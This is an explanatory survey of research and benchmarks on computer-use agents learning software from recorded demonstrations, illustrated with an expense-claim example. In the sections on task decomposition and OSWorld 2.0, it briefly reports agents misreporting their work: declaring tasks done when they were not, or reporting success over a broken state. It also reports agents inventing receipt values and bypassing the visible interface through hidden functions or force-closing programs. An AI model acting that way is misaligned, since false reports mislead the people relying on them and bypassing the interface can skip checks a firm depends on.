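# When will general-purpose AI agents learn new software from a few demonstrations?

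## What counts as learning software from a demonstration?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, by reading the screen and sending clicks and keystrokes. Some agents also run commands or write code. People usually direct an agent with a written instruction, but they can also guide it with a demonstration, which is a recording of themselves doing the job on a computer. Researchers and companies that describe agents as learning software this way may mean any of several abilities, some much harder than others.

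Suppose an employee wants an AI agent to file her expense reports in a portal that her firm built and nobody outside the firm has seen. Each claim needs one line per receipt and a cost centre from a drop-down list. Staff tick a confirmation box last, because ticking it locks the form. *Work2Skill* (2026), a paper on turning recordings into reusable instructions, uses nearly the same case. The request "submit my reimbursement" leaves out which portal to use, which receipts to attach and what to check before submitting.

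### The agent loop

*Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude models, describes the loop in which such agents run. A program sends the model the instruction and a list of permitted actions, currently 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model replies with one or more actions, giving the pixel position on the screenshot for each click. The program carries out the actions and returns the results, normally with a new screenshot, and the model chooses what to do next. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches a limit the developer set.

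Suppose the employee types "File my expenses for the Lyon trip" and nothing else. The first screenshot shows the portal's home page. The agent clicks a tile marked "Claims" as the likely match, gets a screenshot of an empty form and begins to fill it in. Nothing in the screenshot shows that ticking the confirmation box locks the form, so the agent may tick it too early. It may also fail to notice the mistake. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking the result.

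In *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on an agent of that name, Tencent's Hy Frontier Team sets the loop out formally. Slightly rewritten, one turn is a draw from the probability distribution

π(rₜ, aₜ | x, hₜ, oₜ; θ)

where x is the instruction, hₜ the recent history, oₜ the current screenshot, rₜ the model's reasoning and aₜ the action it picks. The policy π is the model's rule for choosing, and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training fixes. When the agent stops, a separate program inspects the final state of the machine and scores the attempt. For the expense report, that program would look in the portal's database for a submitted claim with the right lines.

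### What a demonstration contains

A recording usually combines a video of the screen with a log of what the person did. In *ShowUI-Aloha*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a recorder for Windows and macOS that captures the full screen at 30 frames a second and logs each click, drag, scroll and keystroke, with the time and the active window. One entry amounts to "left click at (886, 1068)", so a second model has to identify from the picture that the click landed on the taskbar's search bar.

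*Work2Skill* adds the accessibility tree where the application provides one. This tree, which screen readers rely on, lists the name and role of each on-screen control, so the log can record that the employee pressed a button called "Add receipt". The demonstrations are short, averaging about two minutes and 32 actions across 64 personal and office tasks.

None of this includes the person's reasons. The employee's recording shows her choosing cost centre 4410, but not whether she always uses it or chose it only because Lyon was a sales trip. She left the "client" field blank, perhaps because it is optional or because this trip had no client. One recording fits many different procedures, which can give different results when the next claim differs from this one. OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, the guide to a recording feature whose first example is filing an expense, advises users to address this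 gap by naming the inputs that vary before they start and adding hidden preferences, such as field defaults, afterwards.

### Learning in context and learning by training

The survey of earlier work in *Computer-Use Agents as Judges for Generative User Interface* (2025) distinguishes two ways that recorded human work can shape an agent. One is in-context learning, in which the developer puts the recording, or a text made from it, in the model's input and leaves the weights unchanged. In the notation above, the policy becomes π(rₜ, aₜ | x, hₜ, oₜ, gₜ; θ), where gₜ is the part of the demonstrated procedure that matters at step t. Once that text leaves the input, it is no longer available to the model, so developers save it as a skill, a written procedure that the agent can load again. For repeatable tasks, Anthropic recommends a simple form of in-context learning, pasting screenshots and actions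 from a successful run into the prompt.

The other route changes the model's weights, θ. In fine-tuning, developers collect many trajectories, which are complete sequences of screens and actions, and adjust the weights until the model tends to reproduce the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks in a live environment, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely.

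*UI-Mate* went through both kinds of training and then received demonstrations in context, so its results show roughly what each contributed. The Tencent team tested the model on OSWorkerBench, its own set of 100 long office tasks, and measured strict success, the share of tasks in which every required end condition holds. Given only instructions, the trained model reached 41.0%, compared with 23.3% for the underlying model. On 33 of those tasks, adding a single demonstration raised the trained model's strict success from 17.2% to 35.4%. The two routes overlap, because the team had trained the model on cases where a demonstration matches the screen, departs from it or has nothing to do with it. A model can therefore learn a portal from one recording partly because earlier training taught it how to use recordings.

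The employee can use only the in-context route, because she might record herself filing one to three claims, and no one will gather thousands of trajectories from a portal that a single firm uses. Researchers call a setup few-shot when the agent receives between one and about ten demonstrations, and zero-shot, or instruction-only, when it receives none.

### Three degrees of transfer

The least demanding test is repetition. The tester resets the portal and asks the agent to file the same Lyon claim again. This has no practical use, but it shows whether the agent can follow what it saw. The 33-task comparison in *UI-Mate* is a test of this kind, with each demonstration converted from a stronger agent's successful run of the same task. The demonstrations helped a lot, but even with them the agent failed nearly two-thirds of the tasks. If nothing on the screen had moved, a program that replayed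 the clicks might have done better.

The next case is the same workflow on new data. In March the employee goes to Turin, with five receipts instead of two and a different cost centre. This is the work she wants to hand over. *Work2Skill* tests it by altering each of its 64 tasks within the same application; for example, a flight booking gets a new destination, date and seat preference. Skills made from the original recordings raised strict success on the altered tasks by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The best result was a rise from 45.3% to 54.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhang and colleagues changed file names and folders between the demonstration and the test. Their agent succeeded on 19 of 30 tasks with the demonstration and 11 without it. The difference is big, but the sample is small and the model, GPT-4o, is much older.

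New data can also lead to parts of the workflow not shown in the recording. A hotel bill in Swiss francs may open a currency panel, and a claim above some limit may require a manager's name. It is therefore not always clear whether an agent faces new data or a new task. *UI-Mate* has a second set of 45 tasks that are borderline in this way. Each comes with a human recording of a related task that has the same workflow structure but different values, starting state and execution details. The paper leaves the overall result on this set to future work.

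The most demanding degree is doing a different task in the same software. After showing the agent how to file a claim, the employee asks it to correct one that finance rejected, or to approve her team's claims. The recording still helps a little, since it shows the main menu, the look of the forms and how the portal saves a draft. The agent has to work out the rest by exploring and by using what it knows about similar systems. A new colleague can do this after a few weeks of filing claims, and this ability comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by having learned a piece of software. The altered tasks in *Work2Skill* and *ShowUI-Aloha* keep the logic of the task shown, so neither result shows whether an agent can do this.

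### What the model knew beforehand

An agent that succeeds after a demonstration may have been able to do the task without it. Language models train on public text, including manuals and tutorials, and Zhang and colleagues note that early agents relied entirely on such general knowledge. Their own tests use programs that are widely discussed online, such as Chrome, GIMP and LibreOffice. The Tencent team expects demonstrations to matter most for in-house applications and for conventions missing from public data.

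To separate the two, researchers run the same tasks under the same conditions with and without the demonstration. The difference in results is the paired gain. *Work2Skill* allows this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With a skill made from a recording of the same task, strict success rose from 71.0% to 78.7% on 286 general tasks in common desktop and web software, and from 23.4% to 48.4% on 64 personal and office tasks, many of which depend on details of one user's affairs. This fits the idea that a demonstration helps most where the model knew least, but doesn't prove it, because the second set also left more room for improvement.

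An agent may not know a program's interface, a firm's conventions for using it, or both. In a widely used accounting package, it may already know where the "New claim" button is but not that this firm books taxis under code 4410. In the employee's portal, it starts out knowing neither. A test of whether agents can learn unfamiliar software has to use software whose interface and conventions are both unfamiliar, so a benchmark built on well-known products is not enough.

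### From programming by demonstration to agents

The idea is half a century old. David Canfield Smith's Pygmalion, the subject of his 1975 Stanford thesis, let people build a program by working through an example on the screen. This approach became known as programming by demonstration, or programming by example. Halbert's thesis, *Programming by Example* (1984), developed it further. Cypher's Eager (1991), developed at Apple, constantly monitored the user's actions and, when it detected a repeating pattern, wrote a program to finish the repetition.

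Ordinary users got the simpler macro recorder, which stores keystrokes and clicks and plays them back. A macro of the Lyon claim would file that claim again with the same amounts, and it would click on the same spot even if the button had since moved. Lieberman, in *Your Wish is My Command*, called generalization the central problem of the field. The front matter of *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection describing 18 programming-by-example systems, includes a complaint that computers by then offered every kind of macro capture but still no programming by example.

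Businesses later adopted robotic process automation, a more robust form of the macro. The software records an employee's actions on screen, or a developer writes the list of actions, and the resulting script runs with new values for each case. It handles new data well as long as every case follows the expected path. If someone renames a field, moves a button or adds a pop-up, the script stops or types into the wrong place.

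Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, drew lessons from three programming-by-demonstration systems she had helped build, and two apply directly to today's agents. First, the system must generalize from a handful of examples, because users will rarely give more. Second, high accuracy may not be enough. One wrong step in the middle of a web script usually made the whole script go wrong, and the system still reported success. Administrators distrusted a tool that might be right 99% of the time if the other 1% could wipe a client's hard disk.

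### Why the claim has no date yet

Predicting when agents will learn software from demonstrations requires fixing four things: the degree of transfer, the number of demonstrations, the success rate and the software. An undemanding version would require an agent to fully complete half of a set of tasks in common desktop programs, given one recording of each task. Agents had met this standard by October 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 79.4% on the 286 general tasks in *Work2Skill*. But it had also reached 78.0% without any recording, so this version mostly tests the agent's general skill rather than its ability to learn from demonstrations.

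The answer depends on each of the four settings. On the personal and office tasks, the same model with the same kind of help fully completed exactly 50%, so the event has already happened if the threshold is 50% and is at some unknown point in the future if the threshold is 90%. The scoring rule matters as much as the threshold. GPT-5.5 earned an average of 85 points out of 100 on those tasks while fully completing fewer than half. An expense claim with every amount correct but the wrong cost centre would score well on points, but the finance department would still send it back.

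With more recordings, an agent has to generalize less. Sheepdog, one of the systems that Lau describes, learned to repair a laptop's network settings from several experts' recordings, each made in a different network environment, and could then apply the right settings whatever the starting configuration. Three recordings from the employee, one with foreign currency and one above the approval limit, would likewise cover some situations that would be new to an agent that had seen only one. A forecast that allows ten demonstrations therefore sets an easier test than one that allows a single demonstration, even at the same success rate.

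For the employee, a useful test would be roughly whether the agent, given at most three recordings of a portal absent from the model's training data, files 98 of her next 100 claims correctly without anyone correcting it. Handling rejected claims, which she never demonstrated, would be a further milestone that could come years later.

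## How does an agent turn a recording into a procedure it can reuse?

The employee's recording of the Lyon claim is a two-minute video and a list of mouse and keyboard events. An agent cannot follow the recording in that form, so software has to turn it into a description of the procedure and then give the agent the relevant part when it is needed.

Four research systems turn recordings into reusable procedures by describing the recorded actions in words, but they differ in what they save and how much of it they show the agent at each step. DemoCUA is the part of *UI-Mate* that works from demonstrations. ShowUI-Aloha, built by Zhang and colleagues, writes a commentary on each recorded action and plans from it. In *Work2Skill*, an agent studies the recording and writes a skill. In *OS-Marathon*, Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026) built GraphDemo for long repetitive jobs, such as entering a stack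 of receipts one by one.

### Capturing the screen and the input

A recorder has to film the screen and link each input event to what was on the screen at that moment. Zhang and colleagues log each key press and release separately, so typing "GITHUB" into a search box produces a dozen lines.

WorkRecorder, the recorder in *Work2Skill*, also tries to name the control under the pointer. It searches the accessibility tree for controls whose boundaries contain the click and prefers small, interactive ones, so that it picks the "Add receipt" button and not the panel behind it. On a remote Linux desktop, however, a background process reads the whole tree only every two seconds by default, so the stored copy may be missing a new pop-up. If a click has no match, the software can assign it the nearest suitable accessibility event within three seconds. If an employee sets two drop-down lists in quick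 succession, one of them could therefore get the wrong label. *Work2Skill* describes these time windows as tolerances and gives no measured error rate.

WorkRecorder also picks still frames, mostly around clicks, drags, keyboard shortcuts and window changes. The most useful frame is often the one after the action, because it shows the result, such as a form locking when a box is ticked. The recorder therefore waits until the screen stops changing, by default until two samples in a row match. If the screen never settles, it either saves the frame it has and flags it for review or saves nothing. It keeps the full video as a backup and converts all times to positions in that video. It won't start a remote recording if the two machines' clocks differ by more than two seconds.

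The extra streams seem worth collecting. When the researchers withheld the stills, the control names or the key logs from the model writing the skill, average scores on 64 tasks fell by 5 to 11 points out of 100.

### Labelling each action

ShowUI-Aloha first tidies the log with an ordinary program. The program joins separate keystrokes into typed text, combines a press, a movement and a release into one drag, and deletes the stray single click that precedes a double click. For each remaining action, it takes two images from the video, a full screen and a close-up of where the person acted. It marks a click with a semi-transparent red X and a drag with a red line.

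A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then receives both pictures, a short hint about the type of action, and a summary of up to three earlier steps. It fills in four fields: what the screen shows, why the person probably acted, what they did, and what should change as a result. For the taskbar click that Zhang and colleagues logged, the expected change is that a search panel opens. A last filter removes any screen coordinates from the text.

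The model guesses the reason in that commentary, because the recording does not contain it. The expected result is easier to trust, because the next frame usually shows whether it happened, and the agent can later compare it with the live screen.

In *Work2Skill*, much of an action's label can come from the accessibility tree, as in the caption "Left Click push button - Calendar". Many programs expose little or no accessibility data, and for those the system depends on pictures of the screen.

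### DemoCUA: dividing the job into subtasks

DemoCUA labels actions in much the same way, noting the state of the screen, the person's intent, the action and the visual cues that identify its target. It then groups the actions into a few subtasks. In the notation of *UI-Mate*, slightly rewritten, a demonstration d with m subtasks is

d = (s₁, …, sₘ), where sᵢ = (ℓᵢ, vᵢ, uᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the goal of subtask i in plain language, vᵢ is a completion criterion that the agent can check on the screen, and uᵢ is an ordered list of action descriptions. The Lyon recording might become this:

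| Goal (ℓ) | Completion criterion (v) | Action descriptions (u) |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new claim | An empty claim form is on the screen | Click the "Claims" tile; click "New claim" at the top right |
| Enter the receipts | The form has one line per receipt | Click "Add receipt"; copy the amount into the "Amount" field; repeat |
| Set the cost centre | The "Cost centre" list shows the right code | Open the list; choose the code |
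| Submit the claim | The page shows a claim number | Tick the confirmation box; click "Submit" |

DemoCUA's action descriptions use wording like "the 'Submit' button below the receipt table" instead of the coordinates a macro would store. The agent has to find the button itself, so the description is guidance that no program could run directly.

At each step the agent receives only part of the demonstration. If subtask k is the active one, that part is

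gₜ = Φ(d, k) = (ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ; ℓₖ, vₖ, uₖ)

In words, the agent sees the goals of all the subtasks, marked as done, current or still to do, plus the criterion and the actions of the current subtask alone. This is the gₜ that the policy π takes as an extra input when it has a demonstration. The number k works as a pointer, or bookmark. When the agent judges that the screen meets vₖ, it reports the subtask complete and the pointer moves:

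k becomes min(k + 1, m) if the agent reports completion, and stays the same otherwise.

Progress therefore depends on the state of the screen, not the number of actions taken. If it takes three extra clicks to dismiss a cookie notice on the portal, the pointer does not advance during those clicks.

In one of the paper's examples, the task was to make a character fire bullets on a timer in Godot, a program for making video games. The demonstration contained 323 actions in seven subtasks. At step 105, the agent's checklist showed four subtasks done and a fifth in progress, whose description alone listed 72 milestones. By then the agent's software had condensed the first 64 steps into a summary and kept only the five latest screenshots as images, so the checklist was also the agent's most dependable record of its progress.

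The pointer has two weaknesses that follow from its definition. It never moves backwards, so if the agent reports the receipts complete when one is missing, the detailed steps for adding a receipt disappear from its input. The agent also decides for itself when a criterion holds, so it will move the pointer too soon if it wrongly believes an action worked.

Repetition is also hard to represent. The Lyon trip had two receipts and the Turin trip has five, but the list of subtasks can express "once for each receipt" only in the wording of a goal. In a pilot on ten related tasks, the Tencent team got a net benefit by copying the demonstrated segment once for every item in the new task, though the results were unstable.

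### Why showing the whole demonstration confuses the model

*UI-Mate* reports that giving the model the entire recording can make it lose track of its progress and follow steps from later stages. This could happen with the expense form. The screen looks almost the same after the first receipt as after the last, with the confirmation box visible and empty both times. After the first receipt, an agent with the entire recording in its input can match the screen to the step where the employee ticks the box. If it follows that step, it locks an incomplete claim. An agent that sees only the details of "Enter the receipts" has no instruction about the box.

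The Tencent team reports this as an observation, without a controlled comparison. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed their planner's memory of its earlier decisions, and the agent completed 15 of 30 tasks instead of 19, even though it still had the demonstration. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that agents need help tracking where they are in a task as well as knowing what to do.

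### When the screen and the recording disagree

DemoCUA gives the live screen priority over the recording. If the firm renames the "Submit" button to "Send for approval", the agent should click the renamed button. It should skip any step that refers to a field that no longer exists.

In training, a model can learn to copy the next recorded step without looking at the screen, because that step is usually the correct action. To prevent this, *UI-Mate* includes mismatched demonstrations in its training data, but keeps matching ones in the majority so that the workflow is still useful to the model. The training examples also leave out minor actions, such as scrolling, clicking into a field and closing a pop-up, so the model has to work these out from the screenshot even when the workflow fits perfectly.

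The paper is inconsistent about how much the agent sees afterwards. One passage describes a short summary without low-level actions, while others describe the full action list of the current subtask. The full list matches the formula for gₜ and the team's finding that more detail works better once a model has learned to check the screen.

Giving the screen priority works well when the recording is out of date, but it helps less with conventions the screen does not show, such as leaving the confirmation box until last. The written procedure has to state that order.

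### GraphDemo: searching the recording at each step

Wu and colleagues study tasks that repeat one procedure for many items, such as 20 receipts, with some work before and after. A person demonstrates the procedure on a few items and the agent has to do the rest. The researchers reject putting the raw demonstration in the agent's input, partly because a demonstration for a single item takes about 30 steps and 9 million tokens, the units in which models read text and images. UI-Mate's larger model had room for 128,000 tokens in its tests, about a seventieth of that.

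The 9 million figure is hard to reconcile with UI-Mate's software, which allows 1,800 tokens per screenshot. At that rate, screenshots before and after each of 30 steps would take about 108,000 tokens. Wu and colleagues must be counting much more than that, but they do not explain what. Their other objection, which does not depend on the count, is that at any moment the agent needs only the few recorded steps that resemble its current one, and the rest dilute them.

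GraphDemo stores the demonstration as a causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for one recorded step and holds a short text and the screenshots. Each arrow carries the action that led from one state to the next. The nodes form two levels, with broad stages such as "navigate to the folder" above the individual steps. Each step also records its goal and the reason for it.

The text of the whole graph stays in the agent's input as an overview. At every step the agent plans an action, and the software finds the node that best matches the plan and adds the screenshots of that node and its neighbours to the agent's input for the next step.

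This suits repetition better than a pointer does. After the third receipt, the agent can plan to open the fourth and find the same part of the graph again, as often as it needs to. But the graph only shows how to enter a receipt. It doesn't record which receipts are already in the form, so the agent has to keep track itself. Wu and colleagues found that stopping early was a common failure. In one insurance claim, GPT-5.4 entered two of five documents and moved on to the email.

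The search also starts from the agent's own plan, so a bad plan can retrieve the wrong pictures. Without a demonstration, one agent clicked "Upload receipt" before opening any receipt, then invented the date and amount. The neighbouring nodes might correct such a plan by showing the person reading the receipt first. But Wu and colleagues call the demonstration a soft guide, because the agent does not have to follow it and it cannot help the agent recover after the agent strays from it.

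The DemoCUA paper also tested dividing the work itself, with one agent planning the job and a new agent handling each receipt. This did worse overall than a single agent. In one run, the agent on the fifth receipt deleted uploaded files it had judged to be wrong, looked for the originals in the wrong folder and gave up. The next agent had no record of this. It found a form with its numbers already filled in, uploaded a receipt and reported success. DemoCUA avoids this kind of failure by dividing only the instructions, so one agent does the whole job with a single history.

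### Work2Skill: writing a skill

DemoCUA and GraphDemo keep a record of particular steps. A skill in *Work2Skill* is more like a page from a training manual, and a model writes it by investigating the recording instead of processing it from start to finish. The model can list the files, read the action log, open selected stills and sample frames from any part of the video. If it can't tell which control a click hit, it looks at the frame where the click happened and then at a later one to see what changed. It drafts the skill as it goes and returns to the recording when it finds a gap in the draft. In *Work2Skill*'s tests, this method scored about 4 points higher than instructions that fixed the order of the stages, but it used somewhat more tokens.

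The resulting skill is a text file with a name, a short description and the procedure. The model should replace details of the demonstrated case with descriptions that fit any case, so "enter €84" becomes "enter the amount on the receipt". It should keep the order of dependent steps, the conditions for stopping and the visible signs of success. If the recording leaves something unclear, the model has to add a check that the agent can make on the screen or note what is unclear. A good skill for the portal would include a note that the recording shows code 4410 for a sales trip to Lyon but does not show how to choose a code for other trips.

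In one example chosen by the authors, the agent had to book a restaurant for ten people and deal with fallback restaurants before the final confirmation. The generated skill included instructions to recheck fields that might reset when the agent changed pages, and to confirm only after finishing with the fallbacks. GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements with this skill. When it used text produced from the same recording by either ShowUI-Aloha or Demo2Tutorial, a system that turns recordings into software tutorials, it made the main booking but left other parts unfinished.

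Before the software accepts a skill, it checks the file's format and confirms that the model read the final version. It also warns about fixed coordinates, local file paths and timestamps, which suggest that the text is still tied to one case. None of these checks shows whether the skill works, and the system does not try it out while writing it, so its first test would be a real claim.

When a task begins, the software adds the skill to the agent's standing instructions as text, without the recording or a pointer. The agent therefore sees the whole procedure at once, which seems to contradict the finding in *UI-Mate*. The difference is probably the kind of text. A skill states general rules and leaves most individual clicks to the agent, while a full demonstration can contain hundreds of similar, specific steps. DemoCUA and GraphDemo also keep a short overview of the whole job visible to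 the agent and limit only the detail.

### Recording features for ordinary users

The Tencent team packaged DemoCUA in a desktop program, the UI-Mate App. The user records a task on a Mac, and the program saves the video and the input. It groups the events into actions, and a vision-language model describes each action from a pair of frames. The user can correct the descriptions, and the program stores the corrections separately from the originals. The finished workflow goes into a personal library. When the employee wants to file a claim, she chooses the workflow herself and attaches it to the request.

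The program needs permission to record the screen and to control the computer through the Mac's accessibility functions. It doesn't include a model, so the user has to connect it to one, either on a server or, with a smaller version of UI-Mate, on the same machine. While the agent works, the user can watch each step, pause the agent or send it a message. A Linux version exists, and *UI-Mate* describes Windows support as in progress.

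*Work2Skill* describes two recording features, OpenAI's Record & Replay and Anthropic's "Record a skill", as versions of the same approach for ordinary users. Anthropic documents its feature in its guide to creating custom skills. The skill files in *Work2Skill* follow a format that Anthropic's engineers described in October 2025.

*Work2Skill* compares its skills with the text from ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, but it doesn't test the commercial products Record & Replay and "Record a skill", so it gives no success rate for either.

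## How well do agents use software that nobody has shown them?

A demonstration can help only with work that the agent would otherwise get wrong. If an agent already files 86 of 100 expense claims correctly from a one-line request, a recording of an employee filing claims can help with at most the other 14. The agent's score from instructions alone therefore limits how much a demonstration can add, and that score depends heavily on the kind of work. In 2026 the best agents fully completed more than 85% of short tasks in common desktop programs, but under half of a set of jobs, most of which take a person over an hour. In one very simple puzzle with unfamiliar controls, leading models succeeded less than 7% of the time.

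### Short tasks in well-known programs

A popular test of this baseline is OSWorld, which the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks, but most evaluators leave out eight that need Google Drive. According to the project page, *OSWorld*, each task has a configuration that sets up the machine and a script that checks the result.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a typical run in its review of the benchmark. The agent gets a written instruction and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer, running Ubuntu Linux. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation that is already open. The agent sends its clicks and keystrokes as short pieces of Python code, and any sequence of actions that reaches the target state passes the script's check. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, usually because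 the program lacks the requested function, and the agent is supposed to say so.

The median task needs six clicks, key presses or text entries, and only about 12% of tasks need more than 20. In the original tests, people took a median of two minutes per task.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab corrected many of the tasks in OSWorld and called the result OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results updated on 7 August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, the best score for a model without extra channels for code or accessibility data. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which could also act through code, scored 90.2%. The human baseline is 72.36%, and the best model in the original tests scored 12.24%.

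Agents have therefore passed the human baseline, but that baseline is weak. The testers were college students, and Epoch AI expects that some of the longer times came from people learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. They also worked on the uncorrected versions of the tasks. The comparison does not show that agents do better than people who use these programs every day.

The number of turns an agent may take also affects its score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 turns, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Most entries are based on a single run. One model, Holo3, was run twice, and its scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so a gap of a point or two between agents is weak evidence that one is better.

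WindowsAgentArena applies the same kind of instruction-only test to Microsoft's operating system. The Tencent team's agent scored 66.2% there and 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified. *UI-Mate* presents these as the best results among the open-weight systems (those whose weights anyone can download) it compared. The tasks differ, so the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of changing operating systems. Epoch AI cites better evidence of that effect from Wang and colleagues, who found that training on a second operating system improved an agent's results on the first. But an agent trained on only one system did worse on the other than an agent trained on that other system. Skill with software seems to carry over in part, which is encouraging for the employee's portal but does not guarantee that an agent could use it.

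### What an OSWorld score measures

One reviewer at Epoch AI inspected every OSWorld task, and a second checked a random sample. They concluded that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks, such as force-quitting a frozen word processor, using only a terminal, the window in which a user types commands. In another 30%, a script can replace much of the clicking. For example, a few lines of Python can fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, and the result gets full credit from the checking script.

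Separating agents that have a code tool from those that lack one does not fully solve this problem, because the reviewers saw some models without such a tool download Python packages anyway. The 86.0% is still good evidence of skill with graphical interfaces. Even if Claude Fable 5 passed every task in the two groups that Epoch AI identified, which make up about 45% of the benchmark, it must also have passed roughly three-quarters of the rest to reach that score.

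Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. In one, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big, and the scoring script accepts any reduction in zoom, even to an unusable 10%. In another, the user asks for hire cars from the 10th to the 11th, and the script fails any agent that does not set the pick-up and drop-off times to noon. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, which can change. If these faults remain, scores of 86% to 90% may be close to the highest an agent can reach honestly.

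Many instructions were also ambiguous. One task is to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One reviewer thought the wording was too unclear to follow, and the other thought the meaning could be guessed. Reviewers who knew the usual conventions for such documents were less likely to object. A demonstration could resolve this kind of ambiguity in seconds, so some OSWorld failures may be the kind that demonstrations fix best.

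Some of this criticism has answers. Epoch AI itself considers the terminal tasks appropriate in a broad test of computer use, as long as readers know about them. XLANG Lab has kept correcting the tasks, though each correction makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. The lab's newer benchmark, described in *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), uses 31 websites that the lab hosts itself, and each release has a fixed version number.

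Agents can still use scripts, however. Yuan and colleagues judged that GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code, files or programming interfaces in 77 of the 108 new tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 15. A recording of clicks may be of little use to an agent that works mainly through scripts, although the agent still has to find out that Lyon goes under cost centre 4410.

### Work that takes a person an hour or more

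OSWorld 2.0 contains much longer jobs. Two annotators' estimates put the median at about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. One of the tasks closely resembles the employee's. The agent has to claim the costs of a conference and a talk at Stanford through ExpenseFlow, the lab's stand-in for Oracle's expense system. A policy document, open at the start, lists the account code for each type of cost. The receipts are in an email inbox, the charges are in a bank account, and the traveller's personal details are in an earlier claim. A receipt from the rental site Airbnb shows a nightly rate, a fee, taxes and a total, and only the total is the correct amount to claim.

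The situation can also change while the agent works, for example when a new email alters the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is simulated by another AI model. One attempt at this task took 493 steps across five applications.

A script then scores the final state against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average. Epoch AI charts strict success on this benchmark, meaning that the agent passed every checkpoint. Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the June 2026 tests, had a strict success rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 for each task it fully completed.

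Snorkel AI, a data company that supported the project, lists a newer result on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. Claude Opus 5 reached 44.3% strict success and a partial score of 77.7%. A second row for the same model at the same setting shows 31.4% strict success, with no explanation for the difference. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives the higher figure of 44.33% (48 would give 44.44%), so the run may lack results for some tasks.

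Other scores are also hard to compare. Steel.dev, a site that collects scores, lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run. For GPT-6 Astra, Steel.dev lists a partial score of 72.6% on a subset of the tasks. By early October 2026, then, the best agents finished between a third and just under half of these tasks.

Partial scores are much higher than strict success rates because a single mistake fails the whole task. If an agent had the same independent chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would need to pass each one 97.5% of the time to finish half its tasks, since 0.975²⁷ is about 0.5. At 90% per checkpoint, it would finish 6%. Real mistakes are not independent, because one wrong reading of the policy can fail several checkpoints together. An agent that avoids such errors may pass them all, so strict success is higher than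 this calculation suggests.

Few of the mistakes involved clicking. On the expense task, agents read the account codes, checked the bank charges and submitted the report, but the report could still contain wrong fields or lack documents. Claude Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence but got exact daily allowances and attachments wrong. Yuan and colleagues found that agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors and repairing them. In 90 of 108 tasks, GPT-5.5 stopped too early or declared the work done when it was not.

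Strict success also fell as tasks got longer:

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each group has so few tasks that one success changes its figure by four to six points, but the drop after about two and a quarter hours is clear. Claude Opus 5 has probably raised that limit. The 46 tasks under 90 minutes make up only 43% of the benchmark, so unless it completed nearly all of them, its 44.3% must include some longer ones.

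Short tasks can be difficult too. Of the tasks that a person can finish in under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. On a hotel booking site, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around the page. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the agent clicks. GPT-5.5 got past this by reading the site's code and calling its hidden functions directly, and it received full marks.

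Yuan and colleagues counted cases in which an agent bypassed the visible interface, including by forcibly closing programs. They found 27 among GPT-5.5's 108 attempts and 45 among Claude Opus 4.7's. An agent that did this in a real expense portal might skip a check the firm relies on.

### When the task comes with a tutorial

Twenty-two tasks in OSWorld 2.0 require the agent to learn from guidance, which brings them close to learning from a demonstration. Some provide a written guide. In one, the agent fills in a US visa application with the guide open in the next browser tab and has to match each instruction to the right field. Others provide a video, such as a lesson on the video editor Shotcut. A third kind provides earlier work, such as a slide deck whose fonts, layout and colours the agent has to work out from the old slides and apply to a few new ones.

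Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed two of the 22 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed three. GPT-5.5's partial score was 37.5% on these tasks and 49.5% on the whole benchmark. Yuan and colleagues do not report scores for the same tasks without the tutorials, so the effect of the tutorials can't be measured. They may have helped a little with tasks that were harder to begin with.

The agents had the most trouble with video. They could not play it, so they extracted still frames, which don't show how long a transition lasts or how fast something moves. In one task, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the slide effects in a tutorial but then produced flat images instead of the editable objects the task required. The recording systems in the previous section avoid part of this problem by logging input events, which tutorials on video sites don't include.

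### Professional software

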